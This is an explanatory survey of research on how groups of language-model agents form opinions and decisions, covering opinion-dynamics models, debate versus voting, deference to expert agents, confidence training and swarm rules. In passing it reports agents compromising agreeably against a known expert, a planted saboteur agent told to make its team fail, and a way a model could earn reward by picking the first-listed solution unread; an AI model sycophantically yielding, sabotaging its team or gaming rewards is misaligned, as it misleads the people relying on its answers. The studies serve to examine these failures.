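The discussion therefore produces a weighted vote. It isn't anonymous, because if agents 1 and 2 swapped their starting opinions, the group would settle on 40% and answer no. If all three begin completely certain of yes or no, agent 1 decides every question. As in Zelig's committee, a majority vote at the end would not change this.

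In DeGroot's model, the agents forget where they started. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model from 1990 anchors each agent to its initial opinion:

bᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − λᵢ)bᵢ(0) + λᵢ(wᵢ₁b₁(t) + … + wᵢₙbₙ(t))

With λᵢ = 1 this is DeGroot's model, and with λᵢ = 0 the agent never changes its opinion. If all three agents in the example have λ = 0.5, their opinions settle at 82.5%, 45% and 45%. They never agree, so the outcome depends on the designed rule applied afterwards. A majority vote returns no, but the average is 57.5%, which favours yes. That average gives the original opinions weights of about 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27, so the effective sample size is 2.8.

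### Do language models average opinions?

Three studies from 2026 fitted these models to conversations between language models, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model discuss what kind of person "Noah" is, a deliberately empty question. The copies started with five different stances, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and talked for 20 rounds. A sentiment classifier turned each message into a number, and a program then searched for the DeGroot weights that best predicted each round from the one before. The total error was 0.009 for DeepSeek V3, a near-perfect fit, between 0.11 and 0.47 for three other models, and 1.10 for Mistral Large.

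Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that DeGroot's model failed to predict groups' final opinions. They ran 80-round discussions among 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on topics such as Bitcoin, euthanasia and remote work. The prompts told each agent to give its own opinion 80% or 60% of the weight and to divide the rest equally among its neighbours. The agents usually came close to agreement, but DeGroot's model mispredicted their final opinion by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. It correctly predicted whether that opinion would be for, neutral or against 32% of the time, no better than chance.

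The final opinion depended more on the topic than on the starting opinions. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, while groups discussing veganism drifted towards favouring it. One part of DeGroot's theory did hold, in that disagreement shrank at close to the speed it predicts (in the three-agent example, to 40% of its previous size each round).

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) added two terms to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. One is a bias that pulls every agent towards the same fixed opinion, and the other gives more weight to neighbours with similar opinions. They fitted the parameters on some conversations among 30 agents and tested them on other conversations. The bias reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Neither giving more weight to similar neighbours nor anchoring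 agents to their initial opinions made much difference.

| | He and colleagues | Yazici and colleagues | Probine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | An invented person | Eight debated topics | Climate change, vaccines, gun control |
| Source of the weights | Fitted afterwards | Set in the prompts | Fitted to other conversations |
| Test | Next round of the same conversation | Final opinion | New conversations |
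| Result for DeGroot | Good fit for some models | Right speed, wrong destination | Large errors without a bias term |

These designs explain much of the disagreement. A model has presumably picked up opinions about vaccines in training but none about Noah, so He and colleagues' agents had few prior opinions to sway them. Their test was also much easier to pass, because with five agents the program can adjust 20 weights to fit a single conversation, and once the agents agree, almost any weights will predict the next round.

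Predicting one round ahead also hides slow drift. Suppose each round moves the agents 2% of the way towards the language model's own opinion. After 80 rounds, their starting opinions would make up only 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 20% of the result. Yet if disagreement halved every 3.1 rounds without this drift, it would halve every 2.8 rounds with it, a difference that is hard to detect in noisy data. A small bias can therefore largely determine what the agents agree on while barely changing how fast they agree.

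A fourth study, *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. In one experiment, agents received noisy signals about an unknown number, about which a language model has no opinion of its own. The influence weights set by the program, combined with a fitted amount of anchoring, accounted for 74% of the variation in the groups' estimates, compared with 28% for a plain average of the signals.

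When the bias is strong, the emergent rule hardly depends on the agents' starting opinions. In Probine and colleagues' fitted models, the starting opinions' share of the long-run result is the anchoring weight divided by the sum of the anchoring and bias weights. This share is between 0% and 12% for the nine combinations of model and topic. On gun control, the equation for Qwen3 has no anchoring, so a group that was unanimously opposed would eventually move to the supporting side, which would violate the Pareto principle. However, Probine and colleagues warn that the bias term may also reflect the prompts and the way they measured opinions.

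Fitted weights between particular models also need caution. He et al. put five different models into one discussion. Applied repeatedly until opinions settle, the fitted DeGroot weights give Mistral Large 36% of the influence on the final opinion, Qwen2.5 32%, DeepSeek V3 16%, Llama 3.3 9% and GPT-4o mini 7%. But in a second discussion, where the prompts also included each agent's first opinion, DeepSeek V3's fitted weight on Qwen2.5 dropped from 0.76 to zero. Each model also had only one starting stance, so its influence may have come from the stance rather than the model.

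### The martingale theorem

On questions with a correct answer, influence matters mainly if it moves agents towards that answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that influence often does not do this, and that most of the benefit of debate comes from the vote at the end.

Their belief model gives each agent a positive number for every option, as if it held an urn of balls with one colour for each option. An agent with 3 balls for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one has a belief of 3/5 in the right answer, so it gives that answer with probability 60%. It then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each. Formally, the numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws its answer probabilities.

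Suppose five such agents read one another's answers. If c of them are right, everyone's belief becomes (3 + c)/10, which can range from 30% to 80%. On average three agents are right, so the expected belief is (3 + 3)/10 = 60%, the same as before. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that if an agent's belief in the right answer always equals the average belief of the agents it reads, that belief is a martingale.

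This condition holds when identical agents all read one another, as in the example. It can fail if the agents form a line or a ring, because they see different answers and their beliefs diverge. It can also fail if the agents start with different beliefs, although the group's combined belief is still a martingale if all the agents read one another and all the urns contain the same number of balls.

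A more important assumption is that every answer counts as one ball, so a correct proof adds no more than a lucky guess. The model therefore leaves out the quality of the arguments, which is supposed to make debate useful. The theorem shows what happens if agents only count answers, and experiments are needed to test whether they also weigh the reasoning.

The theorem also concerns individual beliefs, and a vote can become less accurate even when individual accuracy stays the same. In the example, a majority of the five is right 68.3% of the time before the debate. This drops to 66.7% after one round because all five have read the same answers and now tend to be right or wrong together.

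In the experiments, five copies of a model answered questions from seven tests, either voting immediately or debating first. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. "Best debate" is the best of nine set-ups, which differed in who read whom and in the number of rounds. The rows that exclude arithmetic were recalculated from the individual test results.

| Model | Tests | One agent | Vote without debate | Best debate, then vote |
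|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | All seven | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Without arithmetic | 70.5 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All seven | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Without arithmetic | 60.2 | 69.7 | 67.4 |

Voting alone gains at least as much as debate in three of the four rows, and nearly as much in the other. But Qwen's deficit after debating comes entirely from 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and this debate 76%. On the other six tests, debate neither helped nor hurt it. Voting and debating also differed little in smaller checks with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and with GPT-4.

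Choi and colleagues also tracked the agents' average individual accuracy from the first to the fifth round of debate. It was nearly flat on most tests, as the theorem predicts, though Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. This comparison leaves out the change from answering alone to the first round of debate. Single Qwen agents averaged 81.4% on arithmetic, but debating agents averaged 54.0% in the first round. Some of this large drop may come from answers that the program failed to read. On school mathematics, the method of extracting answers changed whether debate beat voting. Debate won by 8 points with an older method but lost by 5 with Choi and colleagues' own.

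They then tried to bias debate towards the right answer. In one version, agents keep any answer that matches the previous round's majority, and in another, they adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, these changes raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 75.2% and 75.8%, still slightly below the 76.9% from voting without debate. Results close to voting's are unsurprising, since both versions build majority rule into the discussion. When agents instead kept every correct answer, which requires knowing the answer key, accuracy reached 82.9%. Debate could therefore do much better if agents could recognise correct answers.

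### When debate can beat a vote

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the martingale theorem with a more favourable result by Hu and colleagues (2025). In Hu and colleagues' model, agents try to infer a hidden concept that explains the question and everyone's responses. They multiply probabilities instead of counting answers, so one strong proof can outweigh four weak arguments for the opposite answer.

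According to Yoa and colleagues, Hu and colleagues' theorem requires three things for debate to beat the initial vote: at least one agent must begin with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative, responses must be independent once the hidden concept is known, and some technical conditions must hold. This theorem is compatible with Choi and colleagues' theorem because the two make different assumptions about what a response contributes. An agent that reads a correct proof but can't distinguish it from a plausible mistake is closer to Choi and colleagues' model.

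Yoa and colleagues conclude that agents should debate only when it is likely to help. In their system, a leader first answers alone, and that answer stands if the probabilities of its words indicate confidence. Otherwise, the leader consults other agents one at a time and revises its answer. Yoa and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of full debate, with about 1.3 times the computation of a single agent. Their proof that consultation helps assumes that reading a correct response makes the leader more likely to be right, which is the point in dispute. The agents also have unequal influence by design, since the leader always decides the final answer.

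### Exposure and realized influence

In all these models, an agent can only weigh opinions that it reads. Liu and colleagues distinguish visible exposure, meaning the messages available to an agent, from realized influence, the weight those messages actually have in its next opinion. They give every source j a score sᵢⱼ for reader i. The score is i's exposure to j multiplied by j's "social power", which is higher if many agents, and especially other powerful agents, read j. The realized influence is

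Cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^(1/β) / (sᵢ₁^(1/β) + … + sᵢₙ^(1/β))

where β is the attention width. Suppose three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Attention width β | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (narrow) | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10 (wide) | 34.9% | 33.2% | 31.9% |

Liu and colleagues' two-regime theorem describes the final weights at each extreme, assuming fixed connections and independent starting opinions with equally large errors. With narrow attention, the group herds, meaning a few agents determine its opinion regardless of its size. If one hub is every other agent's top source, and the hub has a single top source of its own, the effective sample size approaches 2 as β shrinks. It is at most 8 once attention is narrow enough, even in a group of a thousand.

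With very wide attention and two-way connections, an agent's final weight is proportional to its number of connections dᵢ. The effective sample size is (d₁ + … + dₙ)²/(d₁² + … + dₙ²), which equals the number of agents n only if they all have the same number of connections. Suppose one agent in a group of ten, the hub, reads all ten agents, and each of the others reads only itself and the hub. The hub has 10 connections and the others have 2 each, so the effective sample size is 28²/136, or about 5.8. Wide attention therefore doesn't fully make up for an unequal network.

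To test this on language models, Liu and colleagues used tasks that require agents to pool what they know. In HiddenBench, each agent receives different clues. In one problem, the agents must decide where a research team should shelter after a chemical spill. The facts known to everyone favour a lodge, but different agents know that the road to it is washed out, that a second site lies in the path of the chemical cloud, and that a third, a ranger station, has a working radio. In Werewolf, villagers combine alibis to identify a hidden enemy.

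The experimenters placed a source of wrong answers at the hub of each network. In HiddenBench, this was an agent that never changed its answer, and in Werewolf, the werewolf, which made a false accusation. Widening attention from 0.1 to 10 raised accuracy in HiddenBench from 9% to 73%. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 61 points in Werewolf, though their detailed results for 16 players show a slightly smaller rise, from 0% to 58.5%.

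The program, not the language model, sets the attention width in these experiments. It calculates the influence weights and then shows each agent just enough messages to cover 90% of the total weight. When attention is narrow, an agent often sees only the hub's message. The experiments therefore show what happens when agents can't read most of their peers' messages, but not how narrowly a language model attends to the messages in its prompt.

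The wrong hub also explains much of the HiddenBench result. With eight agents, widening attention raised accuracy from 8% to 73% when the hub was present, and from 58% to 72% when it wasn't. In Werewolf with 16 players, missing clues mattered more. Even without the false accusation, widening attention raised accuracy from 16% to 58.5%. In an ordinary debate, where agents don't depend on one another's clues, it added only 7 points.

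The agents also combined facts from different messages, which averaging can't do. In the spill problem, one agent with no clue of its own read three messages that recommended three different sites, combined their facts and correctly chose the ranger station. Both main experiments used Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, benefited less from wide attention. It reached only 27% on HiddenBench with the hub present, and without the hub its accuracy fell from 55% to 33% as attention widened, perhaps because it handled the longer prompts poorly.

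### A pricing rule that restores equal weights

Every agent's weights on its sources add up to 1, but nothing limits the total weight that one source receives from all its readers. In the three-agent example, agent 1 receives 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6, and the others receive 0.7 each. Liu and colleagues correct this with a pricing rule:

1. Give every source a price of 1.
2. Divide each reader's weight on a source by that source's price, then rescale the reader's weights so that they add up to 1.
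3. Multiply each source's price by the total weight it now receives, and repeat.

After the first update, agent 1's price is 1.6 and the others' is 0.7. Agent 1's weights become 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18, agent 2's become 0.23, 0.65 and 0.13, and agent 3's change in the same way. If the agents then discussed until they agreed, the final weights would be 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, and the effective sample size would rise from 2 to 2.97. Further updates bring the total weight on each source to 1. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the agents have equal anchoring, all the starting opinions then have equal weight in the group's average, however many rounds the agents discuss. In the model, this makes the average anonymous again.

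The rule was designed to correct an emergent one, and it needs a program that controls what agents read. In HiddenBench with 24 agents and narrow attention, it raised accuracy from 5% to 62%. In Werewolf, it raised accuracy from 0% to 55% with six players but only to 24% with 16, even when the program repeated the updates in each round until the prices settled.

Pricing can also lower accuracy if the agents already read widely. In six-player Werewolf with the widest attention, accuracy was 87% without pricing and 48% with it. For agents of unequal accuracy, Liu and colleagues describe a version that aims to weight each agent in proportion to its precision, but someone has to supply those precisions in advance.

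## Do groups of agents give more weight to the member who knows most?

They do, but usually less than would be best. When one agent is far more accurate than the others, log-odds weights let it decide almost alone. In an open discussion no one sets such weights, so the agents have to work out whom to follow and then follow that agent.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested both steps in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using teams of four language models with no assigned roles. Each agent first answered alone. The agents then shared their answers, talked for four rounds in random order and each gave a final answer. The team's decision was the majority vote among these final answers, with ties broken at random.

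### Finding the expert and following the expert

In three tasks from research on human teams, the experimenters chose which agent would be the expert. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon or a fire on a yacht, and the expert agent receives the official experts' reasoning about every item. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates. The facts that all agents share support the wrong ranking, and only the expert has the facts that correct it.

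The error of a ranking is the sum of the distances between each item's position and its correct position. A random ranking has an average error of 74.7 with 15 items and 5 with four. The identification gap is the difference in error between teams that don't know who the expert is and teams that do. The leveraging gap is the difference in error between teams that know who the expert is and the expert working alone, which is the error added by not following a known expert.

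| Task | Team not told | Team told | Expert alone | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 25.08 | 25.35 | 14.76 | 16.22 |
| Lost at Sea | 31.83 | 30.59 | 20.00 | 19.11 |
| Student Body President | 6.13 | 4.57 | 2.53 | 1.78 |

On the two survival tasks, almost all of the shortfall comes from teams not following the expert. Telling teams who the expert was hardly changed the error, and a leveraging gap of 10.59 remained on both tasks. Teams whose four agents all had the expert's information did about as well as one expert alone (last column), which rules out the discussion itself as the cause.

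Student Body President fits this account less well. Its identification gap is 1.56 and its leveraging gap is 2.04, so not knowing whom to trust explains over 40% of the shortfall. Teams that weren't told whom to trust did worse than a random ranking, presumably because three of the four agents had only the misleading facts. In another version, each agent was the expert on one candidate. Telling the team who knew what reduced the error from 5.03 to 3.80, about halfway to the 2.60 that a single agent with all the facts scored.

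The teams that knew who the expert was were also instructed to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a specific reason, and avoid averaging. A program that searches for better prompts later found a stricter version for the moon task, in which copying the expert's ranking exactly is described as the safest strategy. This prompt reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, while the expert's own error in that test was 13.6. The agents can evidently follow an expert much more closely, but only with instructions that leave little reason for discussion.

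### What the gaps on the benchmarks measure

The three ranking tasks used only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. In the second half of the study, Pappu and colleagues built teams of different models, some much stronger, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These teams answered 100 questions from each of five tests, including SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields).

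Here the expert on each question is a member whose own answer was correct, not a planted expert. If no member was correct, the expert is the model that is most accurate overall. The table's figures are percentages, and "ideal" is the accuracy of a team that picks a correct member on every question where there is one.

| Test | Vote without discussion | Team not told | Team told | Best single model | Ideal |
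|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The study's best-known result is that teams score 6.3% to 41.1% below the ideal. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the gap is (47.5 − 28)/47.5 = 41.1%, or 19.5 percentage points. These figures are presented in the abstract and conclusion as results for teams that knew which member was the expert, but in the results table they are for teams that did not. For teams that knew, the same calculation gives 3.7% to 24.2%.

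The ideal is also very hard to meet, because it requires knowing who is right. It can include lucky guesses, as can the similar figure for the 15 models tested on Colombian law.

The best single model is a more practical comparison. Teams that weren't told which member knew most scored within two points of it on four tests, which is effectively a tie with only 100 questions per test. They did clearly worse only on MATH-500, where a team whose two weakest members scored below 40% alone fell 10.5 points short. Two other forms of discussion reduced that gap to 3.5 and 2.5 points.

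Teams that were told which member was the expert beat the best single model on four tests, for example by 36% to 29% on Humanity's Last Exam and by 83% to 78% on GPQA. But the experimenters chose the expert using the answer key, so naming the expert usually revealed whose answer was right, information a real team would not have. One of the optimised prompts included the statement that the expert's first answer was known to be correct. The result still suggests that the teams deferred only weakly to the expert, because a team that always adopted the expert's answer would have scored 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam instead of 36%.

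Discussion moved the teams towards their stronger members' answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, four models scored 14% when they voted without discussion and 28% after discussion, almost as much as GPT-5 alone. GPT-5's answers must have had far more influence than one vote in four, although nobody had told the other models to trust them.

### Compromise and deference

To find out why teams that knew which member was the expert still did badly on the ranking tasks, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify what the agents did in about 30 conversations per task. It classified whether non-experts deferred to the expert or proposed a compromise, and whether experts held their position or gave way. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with the model's labels 94% of the time.

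In one conversation about the moon task, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the light side of the moon in spacesuits that regulate temperature. Another agent called these points valid and then proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise.

The table shows how strongly each behaviour correlates with how far the team fell short of the expert. A positive number means teams with more of the behaviour did worse.

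| Behaviour | NASA Moon Survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts defer | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-experts compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert holds position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

On two of the three tasks, groups that compromised more tended to do worse, and groups that deferred more tended to do better. On Lost at Sea, none of the correlations is statistically significant. The correlations also don't show that compromise or deference caused the results, because each task combines conversations from three team compositions. If one model both compromises more and ranks items worse, that alone could produce such a pattern.

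Pappu and colleagues suggest that models compromise because developers train them to be helpful and agreeable. This is a hypothesis, since the study did not compare trained models with versions that lack this training. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) did find that agents tend to agree. Agents given no instructions about tone reported strong agreement with 65% to 92% of the contributions they read, depending on the group. Across all conditions, only 9 of 7,797 replies expressed strong disagreement. Telling the agents to be hostile instead of friendly lowered strong agreement by 61 to 82 percentage points, so a prompt can change this tendency even if it comes from training.

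Politeness can also keep agents from raising useful objections. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) presents a model in which discussion helps a team only if agents withhold disagreement less often than a critical rate.

### One expert, one saboteur

Pappu and colleagues tested teams of two, four and eight agents, with one expert per team. On all three ranking tasks, larger teams fell further short of the expert's performance, whether or not they knew who the expert was (correlations between team size and shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59).

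They also replaced the expert with a saboteur, an agent that received the worst possible ranking and instructions to make the team fail. The other agents had no special information. On both survival tasks, the saboteur did little damage.

Near-equal weighting could explain both results. Suppose one of n agents ranks an item 13th, the others all rank it 5th, and the team settles on the average, 5 + 8/n. The error is 8 − 8/n if the lone agent is an expert and 13th is correct, and 8/n if it is a saboteur and 5th is correct.

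| Team size | Error with a lone expert | Error with a lone saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 |

An average with equal weights ignores who gave each ranking, so an expert's ranking counts the same as a saboteur's. The majority vote at the end of the discussion also gives the expert no extra weight. In a team of four, an expert who disagrees with the other three loses three to one unless it has persuaded someone.

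The arithmetic also shows a limit of the team-size experiment. Adding agents reduced the expert's share of the team from a half to an eighth, so the experiment doesn't tell us whether a larger team with proportionally more experts would do worse. (More agents do not reliably help either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, going from three to seven AI judges brought no significant gain in final accuracy.)

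The robustness result is also limited, because each condition had only three runs and the worst possible ranking is easy to recognise as bad. A saboteur with a plausible wrong answer may do more harm, as the misleading peers did in the experiments by Ko and colleagues.

### Other teams, including human ones

Nobody seems to have repeated the planted-expert tasks with the strongest models of 2026. The closest later studies use small or older models, and most find the same weakness. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) mixed two small models in each team, and in six of eight comparisons the mixed team did worse than a team of only its better model. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, Qwen agents scored 58.8% after debating among themselves but 33.7% in a team with Llama agents. Each comparison used 100 questions and a single run.

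Pappu and colleagues contrast their teams with human ones. Earlier psychological studies found that human teams perform as well as their expert once they know who it is. People do much less well when nobody identifies the expert. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compares 500 human group chats with discussions among three small language models on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over. When exactly one model started with the right answer, all three ended with it in about half of the discussions. In human groups with one correct member, everyone ended up right in 48% of cases if the other members started with the same wrong answer and in 21% if their wrong answers differed.

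In reaching these results, the models followed the majority more often than the people did, settled earlier and were less likely to bring up a card that only one of them had chosen. Calling one agent the teacher and the others students did not make the teacher dominate, and sometimes led a teacher who had started with the right answer to abandon it.

Agents respond to evidence of reliability. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models in *Who Convinced Whom?* and found that a stated track record influenced agents more than professional credentials did. But debate made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the agents reconsidered their answers separately. By the end of a debate, the answers of three agents were equivalent to little more than one independent opinion.

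Knowing whom to ask may not be enough either. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), six agents each received one passage of text, and only two contained evidence for the answer. Giving agents a record of which peers had been useful changed whom they consulted, but the study detected no improvement in their answers. Naming the expert also achieved little in the survival tasks.

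### Teaching agents to use confidence

Agents could use each other's confidence to decide whose answer deserves more weight on a particular question, but untrained agents signal confidence badly. In the card puzzle, agents could mark how urgently they wanted to speak, and those with wrong answers marked more urgency than those with right ones. Tak and colleagues then had a facilitator show every agent perfectly accurate ratings of the others' current answers. This improved the results only modestly, so the agents also failed to make full use of the ratings.

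In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to express their confidence and to use that of their peers. Each agent gives an answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10, which the training program converts into a probability w. The agent's reward has one part for a correct answer and another proportional to log(w) if the answer is right and log(1 − w) if it is wrong. An agent whose answers are right 80% of the time maximises the second part by giving a score that converts to 80%, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its expected reward. Because agents also train on debates that include their peers' scores, they can learn when to trust a confident peer.

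The theory drops the martingale theorem's assumption that every answer counts equally. In the urn example from the previous section, an agent that reads three right answers and two wrong ones keeps its belief of 3/5, or 60%. If the right answers are more confident and therefore count for more, adding 1.5 balls each while the wrong ones add 0.5, its belief rises to (3 + 4.5)/(5 + 5.5), or 71%. Zhu and colleagues prove that beliefs in the right answer rise on average if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy.

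With five copies of Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, the trained debate scored between 0.1 points below and 6.2 points above a majority vote without debate. The difference was below two points in 11 of 16 comparisons. The largest gain was for Llama on GPQA, from 29.0% to 35.2%. Confidence probably contributed little to that gain, because agents that started from a more varied set of answers and had similar training without the confidence reward scored 35.0%. When both groups started from varied answers, agents trained with the confidence reward scored an average of 1.6 points higher than those trained without it, across all 16 comparisons.

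### Training on one's own disagreements

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, train a model to judge conflicting solutions without asking for confidence scores:

1. The model solves a mathematics problem eight times.
2. A program picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and puts them in random order.
3. The model reads both solutions and writes new ones.
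4. Training rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, in both the original and the new solutions.

The random order matters because the most common answer is usually the one more likely to be correct. If it always came first, the model could earn rewards by choosing the first solution without reading either.

In the urn model, an agent now adds balls for both its peers' answers and its own assessment of the arguments. Liu, Chen and colleagues prove that the agent's belief in the right answer rises if this assessment favours that answer more strongly than its current belief does. The guaranteed gain shrinks each round, while the agents' answers become more alike and a final vote becomes somewhat less useful. This would explain why accuracy on most of their tests rose in the early rounds and then declined.

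The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests for five copies of a model after one round of debate. The comparison model had ordinary training on the same kind of problems.

| Model | Training | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8 | 33.6 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate | 34.1 | 35.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8 | 52.9 | +0.1 |
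| Qwen3-4B | Self-debate | 54.2 | 57.7 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-debate | 56.7 | 61.6 | +4.9 |

Self-debate training raised the largest model's final score by 8 points, 2.5 from better first answers and 5.5 from more productive debate. Most of the improvement comes from small sets of competition problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, debate added only 0.2 points for the largest model and still lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score.

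Neither method has yet been tested on agents with different knowledge, as in the expert experiments. Both methods used copies of one model, so the agents differed only in whether they happened to solve a particular problem. Still, the methods address the leveraging gap, because they train an agent to give up its own answer when a peer has a better one.

An agent must also learn when to keep its own answer. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) trains agents to choose which peers to consult and how to respond. In ordinary debate on MATH-500, correct agents in the minority switched to a wrong majority answer 51% of the time. The trained agents did so 18% of the time, and accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.0%. Standard training can leave agents too trusting. In one set-up in *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), the accuracy of a small Qwen model with standard training fell from 73.0% to 5.4% when both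 of its peers were wrong.

### Teams that learn how to work together

Another approach leaves the models unchanged and has the team learn how to organise itself. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave three different models 15 mathematics problems to practise on. One member read the transcripts and proposed new strategies for working together, which set details such as who speaks in which phase and who checks whom. The program kept up to ten strategies that worked well on these problems. On a new problem, the team runs every saved strategy, and one member judges the resulting solutions.

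Some strategies give members unequal roles. DeepSeek V3, for example, sometimes found cases that the other two models had missed, but it also made mistakes. In one strategy, it therefore contributes ideas, and the other two check the disputed ones without it.

On five mathematics and physics tests, the team averaged 66.7%. Its best member averaged 48.8%, and an ideal choice among the members' separate answers would have averaged 59.0%. The ideal from the earlier study is therefore not an upper limit, since a team can find an answer that no member had at the start. Part of the gain comes from extra computation, but the best member reached only 58.7% when it worked through the same strategies alone with about as much computation.

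The advantage nearly disappeared for a second team on three tests of knowledge and logic. The team scored 72.8%, compared with 72.1% for one model working through the strategies alone and 79.6% for the ideal choice. At least one of the team's solutions was correct on 87.9% of these questions, but the judge often picked a wrong one. Across eight tests, teams beat their best member by the most on tests where outside models could most easily tell a correct solution from an incorrect one.

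## Can agents reach a common choice with no central count, and what rule results?

Most of the discussions in the last two sections ended with a vote or a judge, but a group can also agree without either. If each agent meets only a few others and adjusts its choice to theirs, all of them may settle on the same one without a program collecting their votes. Engineers use this in robot swarms, which are large groups of simple robots that communicate only with their neighbours.

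### Copying one neighbour or following the local majority

In a standard test for swarms, robots drive across a floor of black and white tiles and have to agree on which colour covers more of it. Kaiser, Potten and Hamann (2023), in *Evolution of Collective Decision-Making Mechanisms for Collective Perception*, simulated 20 robots in an arena two metres square. Each robot senses only the tile beneath it and can send messages 70 centimetres. It always holds an opinion, black or white, and repeats four steps:

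1. Drive around for about ten seconds and measure how often the floor matches its opinion.
2. Broadcast the opinion, for longer if the match was good.
3. Listen for three seconds and store the opinions of up to four neighbours.
4. Choose an opinion for the next cycle.

Designers have two standard rules for the last step. Under the voter model, a robot copies the opinion of one randomly chosen neighbour. Under the majority rule, it adopts the most common opinion among its neighbours.

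The voter model is usually slower than the majority rule but more accurate. Suppose 60% of the messages favour white. A robot that copies one message becomes white with probability 60%, so copying alone does not change white's lead on average. A robot that follows the majority of three messages becomes white with probability 64.8%, so the lead keeps growing. This makes the majority rule fast, but it also enlarges any lead the wrong colour gains by chance. Under the voter model, the longer broadcasts have more time to shift the group towards the right colour.

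Both processes involve chance, so the same starting opinions can lead to different decisions, and axioms such as anonymity apply to the probabilities of those decisions. If all robots broadcast equally, the final opinion under the voter model comes from a single robot through a chain of copies. When every robot is equally likely to meet every other, each has the same chance of being that robot. The voter model is then a dictatorship by lot, which is anonymous and neutral, and if 12 of 20 robots start with white, white wins with probability 60%. In a fixed network with two-way links, however, a robot's chance is proportional to its number of neighbours, which violates anonymity. Both rules preserve a unanimous opinion, even a wrong one, because no robot hears the alternative.

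### Evolving a rule for the swarm

Kaiser and colleagues replaced the last step with a small neural network. It computes a robot's new opinion from the share of neighbours in favour of white, the number of messages received, the colour of the tile under the robot and the robot's previous opinion. All 20 robots run the same network.

An evolutionary algorithm set the weights. It began with 50 random networks and, for 600 generations, tested them and made randomly altered copies, mostly of the better ones. A network's fitness was the share of robots with the correct opinion at the end of a 200-second run. The algorithm tested each network on three floor patterns and the same three with the colours reversed, and counted only its worst result.

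The table shows how often the whole swarm agreed on the correct colour within 400 seconds, and how long agreement took on average when the swarm reached it. A ratio near 1 means the two colours are almost equally common. The last column gives the median of ten networks, all evolved on the easiest floors.

| Ratio of rarer to more common colour | Voter model | Majority rule | Evolved networks |
|---|---|---|---|
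| 0.25 | 100%, 95 s | 96.7%, 70 s | 100%, 56 s |
| 0.52 | 97.1%, 155 s | 83.5%, 85 s | 99.6%, 85 s |
| 0.67 | 83.4%, 193 s | 72.8%, 87 s | 98.0%, 112 s |
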